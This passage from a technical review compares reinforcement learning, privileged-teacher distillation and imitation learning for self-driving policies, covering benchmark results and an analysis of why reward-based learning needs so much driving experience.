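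Rowe and colleagues let the student drive. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws its box-shaped cars fast enough for self-play, but a modern camera network is so large that running and updating it takes far longer than drawing the images. Because reinforcement learning needs billions of steps, they used it only for the teacher, which has 2.7 million weights and trained for 25 billion steps on lists of positions instead of images. The student then trained for 150 million steps. At 0.1 seconds a step, the teacher's training amounts to 79 years of driving and the student's to 174 days.

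In one version of DAgger, the student controls every vehicle in the scene, so each one supplies training data. At each state, the method copies the simulation and has the teacher drive all the vehicles in the copy. The paths they take become the student's training targets.

Rowe and colleagues trained a small camera network in two ways, by copying a teacher and by reinforcement learning. With copying, the network passed a driving score of 60 in about 3,000 times fewer steps. That count excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, so copying reduces the number of compute-heavy steps but not the total experience.

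Up to this point, the student had seen only scenes drawn as boxes. To adapt it to real cameras, the team paired real images with box drawings of the same moments, froze the planning part of the network, and trained the vision part to produce the same internal features from both. A simple version of the student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM with this feature matching and 18.5 without it.

Wang's group at the carmaker Xiaomi trained its planner, DriveZero, without putting the student in simulation. The teacher practised in about 200,000 parallel copies of recorded scenes, mostly among scripted and replayed traffic, and collected about 52 billion transitions, or 330 years of driving, in 21 hours on 96 GPUs. For each of about 100,000 recorded camera frames, the team let the teacher drive for four seconds from that moment and trained the student to predict the teacher's path. The student proposes 64 paths,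 and training corrects only the one closest to the teacher's, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres. A second part of the network learns to pick the best proposal.

*TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained only the perception part of its camera-based student. The teacher had learned by self-play, driving 2.4 billion km in TerraZero, 1.5 times as far as GIGAFLOW. The student keeps the teacher's decision-making layers unchanged and replaces the layers that process positions with DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, plus small trainable adapters. The adapters learned from 1.83 million real frames, about 51 hours of recordings, and 300,000 rendered ones.

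The adapters are trained to match the student's action probabilities to the teacher's, and to give the student similar features for any two scenes that have similar features in the teacher. Xiong and colleagues compare scenes only along the few directions in which the teacher's features vary most. When they trained the student to match every feature exactly, its HUGSIM score fell from 54.8 to 45.6. The teacher scored 56.2 on the same test, so switching to cameras lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

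| Driver | Learned from | HUGSIM (345 scenes) | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | Human driving and simulated recoveries | 38.1 | 94.6 | 54.7 |
| Gigapixel | Reinforcement-learning teacher | 38.5 | – | 50.1 |
| DriveZero | Reinforcement-learning teacher | 39.4 | 94.8 | 51.5 |
| DriveZero | The same, and simulated recoveries | 46.6 | 95.3 | 57.1 |
| TerraTransfer++ | Reinforcement-learning teacher | 51.8 | 95.5 | 59.4 |

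Training on 300,000 frames rendered from the test scenes helped TerraTransfer++ on HUGSIM, though the frames covered only 10% of the scenes' route length. DriveZero had no HUGSIM training. HUGSIM also scores a planned path, which the TerraTransfer++ student tested there does not produce, so the team supplied a gentle stop that always meets the comfort limits. The NAVSIM scores came from a separate student that does plan paths.

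A human driver scores 94.8 on NAVSIM v1, below the systems in the last two rows, but this is poor evidence that those systems drive better. The human gets full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap, but loses points on progress (87.5). DriveZero's best version gets 92.5 for progress and 97.3 for the time gap. It outscored the human by covering more ground in four seconds, at slightly higher risk.

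HUGSIM's Extreme tier is flawed because in some scenes other cars hit the test car whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues found that a program that only accelerates straight ahead scores 22.7 there, more than any policy that reacts to traffic. Rowe and colleagues found a similar pattern. An imitation policy beat their student policy on this tier, but it drove fast, and its collisions over the whole benchmark averaged 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for the student.

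### Self-play from images

A teacher that knows exact positions also reacts to things the student cannot see. Suppose one blind corner in 20 hides an approaching car, and the teacher brakes only there. The student gets 20 nearly identical images, 19 labeled "keep going" and one labeled "brake", so the best copy of the teacher brakes with a probability of 5%. If the penalty is 3 points for a crash and 0.05 for slowing down, an agent that learned from its own crashes would slow down at every blind corner, because going on without slowing loses 0.15 points on average. DAgger does not help, because it still trains the student on the teacher's labels.

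Yuan Yin and colleagues at Valeo trained a camera-based policy without a teacher. *Pictura* describes their simulator, which draws simple shapes on the same processor cores that run the network, at up to 500,000 steps a second on one GPU. Their policy, Alberti, learned by PPO self-play from four camera views of 96 by 54 pixels each. It trained for 50 billion steps, about 35 million km, or one forty-fifth of GIGAFLOW's distance. This was feasible because the image network is small, whereas Rowe and colleagues wanted to train a large one.

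For comparison, the team trained two policies on lists of positions for the same number of steps. One had the full list, and the other lacked a few items that a camera cannot supply, such as other cars' speeds.

| Test | Measure | Alberti (cameras) | Reduced list | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New traffic on the training maps | At-fault collision rate | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| | Red-light violation rate | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
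| | Distance per infraction | 11.6 km | 27.0 km | 33.5 km |
| Road layouts from Waymo recordings | At-fault collision rate | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| | Off-road rate | 0.014 | 0.143 | 0.067 |
| | Goals reached | 86% | 59% | 72% |

Alberti ran more than six times as many red lights, probably because a lamp covers only a few pixels in such small images. Its scores were still improving when training stopped.

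The ranking reversed on the Waymo layouts. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the drawing style, which makes any road look much like the training roads, while the lane spacings and speeds in a list of numbers change from one map to another. These layouts also have no traffic lights, which removes Alberti's main weakness. The images are still simple drawings, so the result is weak evidence about driving from real camera images.

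The blind-corner tests are more informative. The team deleted road users from frozen scenes 88,000 times and checked whether the policies' decisions changed. Deleting a fully hidden road user did not affect Alberti's decisions, but it changed the full-list policy's probability of braking. Each policy then took control of the same car as it approached a blind corner. Alberti slowed down whether or not another car was hidden there, while the full-list policy sped up when the corner was empty.

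### Camera drivers without reinforcement learning

Most camera-based policies still learn from recorded human driving, and they are strong competitors to reinforcement learning. In November 2026, KE:SAI released one with all its data and training code. It has 68 million weights and learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings, without trial and error. KE:SAI's paper, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), has the same title as Wayve's 2018 paper, but its "day" is computing time on eight GPUs.

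Its three stages are all forms of supervised learning, including the one called "posttraining", a term that often refers to reinforcement learning elsewhere:

1. In *pretraining*, the network learns to see, by predicting a labelled map of the surroundings and boxes around other road users.
2. In *midtraining*, it learns to plan a path from the images and the car's speed.
3. In *posttraining*, it also receives up to three points on the intended route. The seeing part stays frozen.

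KE:SAI adds each input only after the network has learned something harder, which keeps the policy from taking shortcuts. A car's current speed predicts its next speed so well that a policy can reduce its training error by continuing as before, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. Similarly, a policy given route points can learn to steer toward the next one without checking the road. KE:SAI therefore also hides each route point 91% of the time, so three-quarters of the training examples contain none.

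One set of weights, without tuning for any particular test, matched the best published results on six benchmarks among policies that only imitate people. Because the comparison was limited to those policies, it does not show how the model would do against TerraTransfer++. The same weights also beat Alpamayo 1, a model that NVIDIA trained on 80,000 hours of driving, in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim.

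Experiments that change only the training examples show more clearly what a reinforcement-learning teacher adds. Rowe and colleagues trained the DrivoR network once on human driving and once with their own method. On HUGSIM, their method raised the simple version's score from 20.7 to 33.2, but the full version, which proposes and ranks 64 paths, improved only from 35.7 to 38.5. Wang's group found a smaller effect on NAVSIM v1. A small version of DriveZero scored 93.9 when it copied human paths and 93.6 when it copied the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the team also gave the teacher different destinations in the same scene, which produced several training examples from one recording instead of just the route the human driver took.

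NAVSIM scores are now so close together that they show little about which approach is better, and KE:SAI adds that a policy can score well on NAVSIM while being too large or slow for a car. It has therefore set up a closed-loop challenge in AlpaSim with NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, using thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries. Each policy has to fit in 16 GB of GPU memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

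## Why does reinforcement learning need so much driving experience?

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of driving mainly because a reward carries little information. It scores what the car did, often long afterwards, and doesn't reveal what would have been better. Several other causes add to this, including random exploration, discarded data and the difficulty of interpreting images. The totals also depend heavily on the task and on how cheaply a simulator can supply driving:

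| Driver | Task | Input | Transitions | Hours of driving | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riedmiller and colleagues, 2007 | Real car follows a known path on an empty track | A few measurements | up to 9,600 | 0.3 | up to 8.6 |
| Kendall and colleagues, 2018 | Real car follows 250 m of empty lane at up to 10 km/h | Camera (compressed images) | about 1,000 | under 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Bouton and colleagues, 2019 | Simulated merge from a ramp into dense traffic | Positions and speeds | 3 million | 417 | – |
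| Tang, 2020 | Simulated double merge | Overhead picture and positions | 10 million | 278 | – |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 | Cross a simulated town (mostly failed) | Camera | 10 million | 278 | – |
| Jaritz and colleagues, 2018 | Drive fast in a rally game | Camera | 140 million | about 1,300 | – |
| Wurman and colleagues, 2022 | Race against champions in Gran Turismo | Exact track and car positions | 1.6 billion | 45,000 | – |
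| Yin and colleagues, 2026 | Drive in simulated towns among copies of the same policy | Simple drawn images | 50 billion | – | 35 million |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025 | All simulated town and highway driving, as a car, truck or pedestrian | Exact positions | 1 trillion | 83 million | 1.6 billion |

Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. The two real cars only had to stay on one empty road, while the GIGAFLOW policy had to learn traffic lights, roundabouts, merging and U-turns. The two merging agents are the most comparable, and each needed a few hundred hours to learn one manoeuvre.

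The table also counts only the final training run. Kendall and colleagues tuned their settings in a simulator before they used the car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues searched automatically for good training settings and trained many more policies to find bugs in their simulator. The trillion excludes all of that driving.

### A reward is a weak signal

A reinforcement learner gets a score for the action it tried, so it has to try other actions and compare scores to find out whether one is better. An imitation learner doesn't need this comparison because every recorded frame comes with the right action.

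Suppose two actions at a junction differ by 0.1 in their average return, while returns vary by about 1 from drive to drive because the traffic differs. If the learner tries each action $n$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For the true difference to be two standard errors,

$$2\sqrt{2/n} = 0.1, \qquad n = 800.$$

The learner needs about 1,600 drives to learn what one example from a good driver would show. A neural network reduces the extra driving by sharing what it learns between similar junctions, but doesn't eliminate it.

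The best measurement of how much experience reinforcement learning needs comes from Rowe and colleagues, who found that it took about 3,000 times as many steps as copying a teacher.

The amount of information in driving experience also depends on the reward. Wayve's car received its forward speed as the reward at every step, so until the safety driver took over, a car heading for the ditch was rewarded as much as one following the bend at the same speed. Nearly everything it learned about steering came from the ends of 11 episodes. The Stanford car learned from a cost at every decision.

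### Consequences arrive late

A reward may depend on a decision made many steps earlier, and the learner has to work out which one. For example, the double merge of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues covers 400 m, including the approach, and takes 25 seconds, during which the car makes about 250 decisions.

The plain policy-gradient method credits all 250 decisions with the same return, so if only five mattered, the other 245 add random noise to the gradient estimate. The variance of this noise grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, so a drive with ten times as many decisions needs about ten times as many repetitions for an equally precise estimate.

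Deciding more often makes the problem worse, even though the driving is no harder. At 20 decisions a second, the same merge takes 500 decisions. GIGAFLOW's policy decides only once every 0.3 seconds in training, which would cut the merge to about 83 decisions. The team chose this fairly long step through an automatic search, and the shorter chain of decisions is a likely reason it did well.

### Good manoeuvres are hard to find by chance

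A learner can reinforce a manoeuvre only after carrying it out. Suppose passing a parked van takes one second, or ten decisions, and a third of the available actions are acceptable at each decision. A policy that acts at random succeeds once in $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, attempts, which take 16 hours. If the manoeuvre takes two seconds, or twenty decisions, the chance falls to one in 3.5 billion, and the first success would take about 220 years.

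Real learners do much better than this because they earn partial rewards on the way. A car that gets halfway round the van may be rewarded for its progress, so training makes the first half more likely before the car has ever completed the second. This is why rewards for speed and lane position make learning so much faster. When partial rewards encourage the wrong behavior, the policy can get stuck, like the merging car that learned to stay on its ramp.

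The form of the actions matters too. Each GIGAFLOW action changes the car's acceleration, so a policy that picks actions at random seldom keeps a steady speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that resetting the acceleration to zero whenever it changes sign makes it easier for agents to wait in place or cruise.

### Rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no reward can make a policy very safe without making learning very slow. Suppose a drive ends in an accident with probability $p$, giving a return of $-r$, and all other drives have returns between −1 and 1.

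Suppose one policy completes 95% of its overtakes and crashes once in 10,000 drives, while another completes 90% and never crashes. If an overtake is worth 1, staying behind is worth 0 and the crash penalty is 100, the reckless policy averages $0.95 - 0.01 = 0.94$ and the safe one 0.90, so training favours the reckless policy. A penalty above 500 would reverse the order. But to outweigh any possible gain from recklessness, the penalty must be at least about $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of a crash per drive. Here that is 10,000.

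Such a large penalty makes returns vary enormously. The variance is the average squared return minus the square of the average return, so

$$\text{Var}[R] \;\ge\; p r^2 - \big(pr + 1 - p\big)^2 \;\approx\; p r^2 .$$

With $r = 1/p$, the right-hand side is about $1/p$. For an accident rate of one in 10,000, the variance is about 10,000 and the standard deviation about 100, even though the returns of all crash-free drives are within 2 points of each other.

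The average of $n$ drives has a standard error of $\sqrt{1/(pn)}$. To estimate a policy's average return to within 0.1, the learner needs

$$n = \frac{1}{p \times 0.1^2} = \frac{100}{p}$$

drives, which contain 100 accidents on average whatever the value of $p$. The last column below assumes 25 seconds per drive, as in the double merge:

| Accidents per drive | Penalty $r = 1/p$ | Standard deviation of return | Drives needed | Driving time |
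|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 289 days |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 million | 79 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 32,000 | 100 billion | 79,000 years |

The last row uses the accident rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give as an example. Its driving time is about eight times GIGAFLOW's whole training run, and it buys only one estimate of one policy's return. Improving the policy takes a gradient, which is harder to estimate. (Proving a finished policy safe by driving it runs into similar arithmetic.)

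Subtracting a baseline hardly helps. If the average return is −0.1, the subtraction changes the return of a crash from −10,000 to −9,999.9.

GIGAFLOW's results seem to contradict the argument. Its collision penalty is at most 3 points plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed, yet the cautious test cars averaged 3 million km between incidents. If each drive were 400 m long, like the double merge, that would be one incident in 7.5 million drives, and by the argument the penalty would have to be about 7.5 million.

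The contradiction mostly disappears when risk is measured per decision instead of per drive. Suppose pulling out in front of a particular van causes a crash half the time, and waiting loses 0.01 points. A crash penalty of just over 0.02 points then makes waiting the better choice, however rarely such a van appears. The learner also doesn't have to rely on the rare crashes of a safe policy, because early policies crash constantly and GIGAFLOW keeps some reckless drivers in its traffic throughout training.

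A critic also helps by assigning a low value to dangerous situations before anything goes wrong. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a simulated car at every position on a stretch of road and mapped the critic's estimates. The estimates were low where the car was cornering too fast and around another vehicle where a collision was imminent. A policy can therefore learn from a near miss, whereas the variance argument is based only on the final return of each drive.

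The argument still holds for risks that stay small even given everything the car can observe, such as following slightly too closely or passing a row of parked vans at full speed when a child might run out. GIGAFLOW's rewards show how a policy would handle such risks. With a discount factor of 0.999, reaching a goal three seconds earlier is worth about 0.01 points. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is at most 4 points. Ignoring the other rewards, a policy gets more reward by saving those three seconds whenever the crash risk is below about 1 in 400.

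Training would therefore not remove a habit that causes a crash once in 100,000 times, and a much larger penalty for crashes would bring back the variance problem. The 3 million km test doesn't rule out such a habit, because the team had reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movement and every other driver was cautious. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by enforcing safety with hard constraints outside the learned policy.

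### Data that the learner uses once

Algorithms also differ in how many times they train on each transition. PPO discards its data after a few updates. GIGAFLOW's advantage filtering keeps only a fifth of the transitions, and training makes three passes over those, so the average transition is used 0.6 times. Wayve's off-policy learner trained on up to 16,000 sampled transitions after each episode, or roughly a hundred uses of each transition the car collected.

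Riedmiller (2005) gives an idea of how much reusing experience can help. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, NFQ found its first successful policy after an average of 197 attempts. An earlier method of Riedmiller's, which trained neural networks online, needed more than 100,000, and a table of Q-values needed more than two million. These are reference figures, not a controlled comparison, and part of the gain comes from NFQ's design, which also protects against forgetting.

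### Four algorithms at one crossing

Most value-based and actor-critic methods train on targets that include their own predictions. This reduces the experience they need but lets errors build up. In October 2026, Xie and Liu measured both effects by training four algorithms on the same simulated crossing without traffic lights.

The learner controls one car's acceleration and receives the positions and speeds of all five cars. It loses points for straying from 18 km/h and for coming close to another car. In the four layouts, one to four of the other cars cross the learner's path. All the algorithms had networks of the same size and made 2.5 million updates, and the researchers repeated each run five times.

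The algorithms differ in how they compute a training target:

- RCPI (rollout classification policy iteration) uses an exact model of the traffic to simulate all nine possible accelerations to the end of the crossing, then trains the policy to pick the best. Its targets contain no predictions by a network.
- FVI (fitted value iteration) uses the model to look one step ahead for each acceleration, and a network predicts the rest.
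- DQN uses one stored transition per target, and its network predicts the rest.
- D-DDPG, a version of DDPG that chooses from a list of actions, also uses one stored transition per target, but trains both an actor and a critic.

Xie and Liu compared the results with a near-optimal solution from a search that took about six minutes per starting position and never crashed. Below, "gap" is how far each algorithm's average return fell short of that solution's, and "drop" is the fall from its best return in training to its return at the end, as a share of the near-optimal return.

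| Algorithm | Experiences until its best policy | Gap | Collisions in 20,000 tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 36.2 billion | 0.55 | 1 | 0.4% |
| FVI | 446 million | 21.0 | 20 | 36% |
| DQN | 154 million | 18.4 | 79 | 11% |
| D-DDPG | 55 million | 9.9 | 26 | 95% |

The algorithms' best policies perform differently, so Xie and Liu also recorded how much experience each algorithm needed to reach two fixed levels of performance. All returns in this task are negative, and the levels were twice and one and a half times the near-optimal loss. At both levels, D-DDPG needed the least experience, followed by DQN, FVI and RCPI.

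D-DDPG probably learned faster than DQN because each transition adjusts its actor directly. In DQN, a transition changes the car's behaviour only if it changes which action has the highest Q-value.

D-DDPG was the most data-efficient algorithm but also the least stable. Its return swung widely in the second half of training and ended far below its peak. Xie and Liu suggest that when the critic overrates an action, the actor moves towards it and the critic then trains on that action, so their errors can reinforce each other. The table shows D-DDPG at its best because the researchers tested the best saved policy from each run. A car that kept training on new data while in service would not have that safeguard, and Xie and Liu advise against using D-DDPG that way.

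RCPI was the most accurate and stable method, but it needed 660 times as much experience as D-DDPG. At a quarter of a second per step, its 36.2 billion model look-ups amount to 287 years of simulated driving. D-DDPG's 55 million experiences include many reuses of the same transitions, so the car had driven for only about 59 hours when it reached that total.

This test was easy for RCPI because it had an exact model. With unpredictable drivers, it would have to average many simulations per action. The simulator also undercounts the collisions real cars would have, because it treats each car as a point and counts a collision only when two points come within half a metre. Even so, collisions became more common as more cars crossed the learner's path. DQN had no collisions with one crossing car, but collided in 1.06% of tests with four.

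### When experience is cheap

Whether a large appetite for experience matters depends on what each transition costs. For $N$ transitions, the training time is roughly

$$N \times (t_{\text{drive}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{learn}}),$$

where the three times are what it takes to simulate or drive one step, to run the network that picks the action, and to train on the result. Sample efficiency concerns only $N$, while compute efficiency concerns the whole product.

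In an object-level simulator, all three times are very short. GIGAFLOW's trillion transitions cost about $8,000 in rented computing, or about 125 million transitions per dollar. A method that needed half as many transitions but twice as much computing for each would cost the same.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also built a simplified simulator with a single car per world, which they used to check for bugs. It fully trains a policy in under 20 minutes. The Stanford car also learned in under 20 minutes, but from fewer than 10,000 transitions. The simplified simulator would generate about 1.4 billion transitions in 20 minutes if it ran at the full system's average speed.

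Each transition takes far more computing time for camera-based policies. Images are harder to learn from, as Wayve's car showed, and they also take time to render. At the 50,000 steps a second that Rowe and colleagues report for Gigapixel, a trillion transitions would take 231 days on one GPU. The photorealistic simulator HUGSIM is about 1,000 times slower than Gigapixel's faster rendering method at the same image size.

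Faster rendering alone doesn't solve this problem. Gigapixel has two rendering methods, and Rowe and colleagues found that the difference in training speed between them shrinks as the network grows. With a large network, needing a thousand times fewer transitions therefore helps far more than rendering faster.

Faster computers cannot shorten $t_{\text{drive}}$ on a real car. At GIGAFLOW's 0.3 seconds per decision, a trillion decisions would keep 1,000 cars driving day and night for nine and a half years. Extra computing per transition is easier to supply than more driving. Wayve's car spent more time training between episodes than driving.

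Exploration can also damage a real car. Tampuu and colleagues describe protecting it with a safety driver or with a conventional controller that takes over when the car strays too far, as on the Stanford car. Neither method works for every skill. Jaritz and colleagues trained their agent in a rally game because it had to learn to slide the car with the handbrake, which they considered impossible to practise on real cars.

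## What reduces the experience needed?

A reward carries little information, so the main way to reduce the driving a learner needs is to give it information from other sources. Copying a privileged teacher does this, while reusing stored transitions and compressing images let a learner get more out of driving it has already done. Recorded human driving, human corrections, a learned traffic model and better-chosen practice scenes can reduce the total further. Each of these methods shifts some of the work elsewhere, and published savings often don't count that work.

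### Human driving plus a reward

Recordings of human drivers contain plenty of ordinary driving but few difficult or dangerous situations. A reward can train the car in any situation a simulator can produce, but learning to drive normally from a reward takes a great deal of practice. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation and reinforcement learning in BC-SAC, a method developed at Waymo and Google.

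Imitation makes the human's recorded actions as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning maximises the return. BC-SAC starts from a weighted sum of the two:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the recorded driving and $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. The return depends on a long chain of decisions, so BC-SAC replaces it with a critic's estimate and adds SAC's entropy bonus:

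$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The critic learns exactly as in ordinary SAC, from the policy's own simulated driving.

A simplified case shows how the two terms share control. Suppose the policy's steering angle follows a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, the human steered $a_h$, and the Q-value rises by $g$ for each extra degree to the left. The imitation term pulls $\mu$ towards $a_h$ with strength $\lambda(a_h-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and the critic pushes it left with strength $g$. They balance at

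$$\mu = a_h + \frac{\sigma^2 g}{\lambda}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 1°, $\lambda$ is 1 and the human steers 2° left, the policy steers 2.2° left on an open road, where $g$ might be 0.2. If a cyclist on the right makes $g$ equal to 4, the policy steers 6° left. In situations the recordings don't cover, the imitation term disappears and the critic alone determines the steering.

Because the policy learns normal driving behavior through imitation, the reward can be very simple. It is zero until the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle or the road edge, then becomes more negative as the distance shrinks. Passing 40 cm from a parked van gives a reward of −0.6. The basic version has no terms for progress, comfort or traffic lights.

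The data came from more than 160,000 km of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which segments would end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again in simulation. The policies below trained on the 10% of segments that the classifier rated hardest. A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road.

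| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than the best imitation method and 40% less often than SAC alone. On all segments, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than BC-SAC, though the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also drove 12% less distance than the human drivers, and a car that drives less far has fewer chances to collide. Lu and colleagues found that a small progress reward recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

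They also sorted 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of closed-loop imitation by cause. BC-SAC clipped other objects in 8 cases against 16 and left the road in 2 against 8. But in 15 of its failures another vehicle ran into it, because the simulated traffic replays recorded movements and cannot react when the car does something the human didn't. Another 7 came from straying into the wrong lane or merging badly, which the reward doesn't penalise directly.

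Adding a lightly weighted reward to imitation learning also helps when the human driver could see more than the learner can. If a driver brakes for a child whom the car's sensors miss, the recording shows braking with no visible cause. *IGDrivSim* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which policies copy recorded drivers but cannot see part of the scene. Adding a reinforcement-learning term with a weight of 0.05, against 1 for imitation, improved the safety measures.

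### Imitation first, then practice in rebuilt streets

Waymo's policies received positions and speeds. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the company Horizon Robotics, applied a similar mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning to a camera-based policy. The policy first learned to recognise lanes and road users, then imitated 2,000 hours of human driving, and then trained by reinforcement learning. It already had sensible driving habits when exploration began, so it didn't have to discover by chance that cars follow lanes.

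For the last stage, the team picked 4,305 recorded clips of dense, risky traffic and rebuilt each one with 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique behind HUGSIM. They trained the policy in 3,968 of them, alternating PPO with imitation updates on the human recordings, and tested it on the other 337.

Two design choices made the reward more informative. The first splits each half-second decision into a steering part and a speed part, each with its own critic. Hitting a moving vehicle counts against the speed choice, while hitting a kerb or leaving the human's path counts against the steering choice, so good steering isn't penalised for a late brake. The second is an extra training term that adjusts options the car didn't take, whereas ordinary PPO learns only about the one it took. If the car hit something ahead, the term raises the probability of every slower option at the decisions that led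 there. If it hit something on its left, the term raises the probability of every option further to the right.

| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Test scenes with a collision | Average distance from the human's path (imitation only = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 1.08 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3% | 1.45 |

The best mixture reduced collisions from about 77 of the 337 scenes to 30. The exact ratio matters less than it appears to in the table, since the runs with four and eight steps differ by only 12 scenes. The directional term mattered a great deal, because without it the same mixture collided in 24.9% of scenes, slightly more than imitation alone. PPO with a sparse penalty therefore added nothing in the training it received. With the directional term but without PPO, the collision rate was 18.7%.

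Rendering the rebuilt streets takes a lot of computation, and RAD's successor, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), avoids it by using the bird's-eye map of features that the policy's vision network computes from the recorded images. When the simulated car drifts 1 m to the left of the recorded one, the simulator shifts this map by 1 m and feeds it to the planner. The method assumes flat ground, and it cannot show anything that the recording car couldn't see. Other vehicles follow their recorded paths, as in RAD.

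RAD-2 also reduces what reinforcement learning has to learn. A planner trained by imitation on about 50,000 hours of human driving proposes many paths, and a second network scores them. The policy-gradient updates train only the scoring network, because a single number per drive gives little information about the dozens of coordinates that make up a path. The planner learns more simply from the same drives, by copying corrected paths. Where the car came close to a collision or fell behind the human, the team slows or speeds up the car along the path without changing the path's shape. The car also follows each chosen path for a short while before choosing again, so credit for the outcome is divided among fewer decisions.

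The training method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which developers of language models use widely. It needs no critic. The policy drives the same clip several times, and each drive's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four drives earn −2, −1, −1 and 0, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. All four start from the same moment, so differences in scene difficulty don't hide the differences between drives. When the drives through a clip all score about the same, Gao and colleagues discard the clip, much as GIGAFLOW discards transitions with small advantages.

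RAD-2 collided in 23.4% of 512 clips chosen for their danger, compared with 53.3% for the imitation-trained planner. On a separate set of clips, it also covered slightly more of the human driver's distance than that planner did. In reconstructed streets with rendered images, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% of 256 clips and RAD in 28.1%, a difference of eight clips. Training in a simulation that takes less compute therefore seems not to have made the planner worse, though this is weak evidence of an improvement.

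### Fine-tuning on proposed paths

Some recent systems apply reinforcement learning without having the policy drive during training. The policy proposes several paths from a recorded moment, a formula scores them, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. This takes much less computation than closed-loop training because it doesn't require simulating what the car would see next. But the policy can't learn from the consequences of its own drift, and learning from them was the main reason to prefer reinforcement learning to imitation learning.

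In *SimWAM*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a planner that uses one front camera in this way, penalizing it for moving far from its imitation-trained version. Its score on NAVSIM v1 rose from 90.3 to 91.9. Most of the gain came from covering more ground (84.0 to 86.5) and staying on the road (98.0 to 99.1), while the score for avoiding at-fault collisions hardly changed (98.6 to 98.5).

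Zhao and colleagues' results on a Waymo benchmark, which scores paths using human ratings, suggest that part of such a gain can be specific to the training scenes. They ran the reinforcement learning on the validation scenes, where the rating rose from 7.99 to 8.29, above the human driver's 8.13. On the held-out test scenes, it rose only from 7.77 to 7.84.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) extends the method to a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and then produces a path. Its reward has three parts:

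- A large language model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation.
- A rule checks whether the path does what the explanation describes, and gives 1 or 0.
- A formula penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerky movement.

Each update needs several sampled answers and a call to the grading model, so running it on all the training data would have taken too much compute. NVIDIA's team looked for examples where the policy's preferences disagree with the reward. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reward scores them 1 and 3. Turning the scores into probabilities with $e^{r_i}/\sum_j e^{r_j}$ gives 12% and 88%, nearly the reverse, so the policy can learn a lot from this example. If the two sets of probabilities already matched, training on the example again would change the policy little. The team mixed the examples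 with high disagreement with a similar number of random ones to keep the training stable.

Reinforcement learning improved the graded quality of the explanations by 45% and their agreement with the paths by 37%. The more striking driving results, such as a 35% lower rate of leaving the road in closed-loop simulation, come from comparing the system with a model that produces only paths. They also include the effect of learning to write explanations, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

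Reinforcement learning helps most where imitation is weakest. In the dangerous clips used in RAD and RAD-2, closed-loop training cut collisions by more than half. On NAVSIM, scoring proposed paths added 1.6 points to a planner that already scored 90.

### Practising inside a learned model

A learner can also multiply its experience by building its own simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network was an early version, and Dreamer, which learned to drive the Donkey car, is a later one. It learns a network that compresses each observation into a short code $z$ and predicts the next code and the reward from the current code and action. The policy then practises on the predictions:

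1. Drive for a while and store the transitions.
2. Train the model to predict them.
3. Start from codes of real moments, let the policy choose actions, and let the model predict what follows for about 15 steps.
4. Train the actor and critic on these imagined drives, then go back to step 1.

The imagined return from a starting code is

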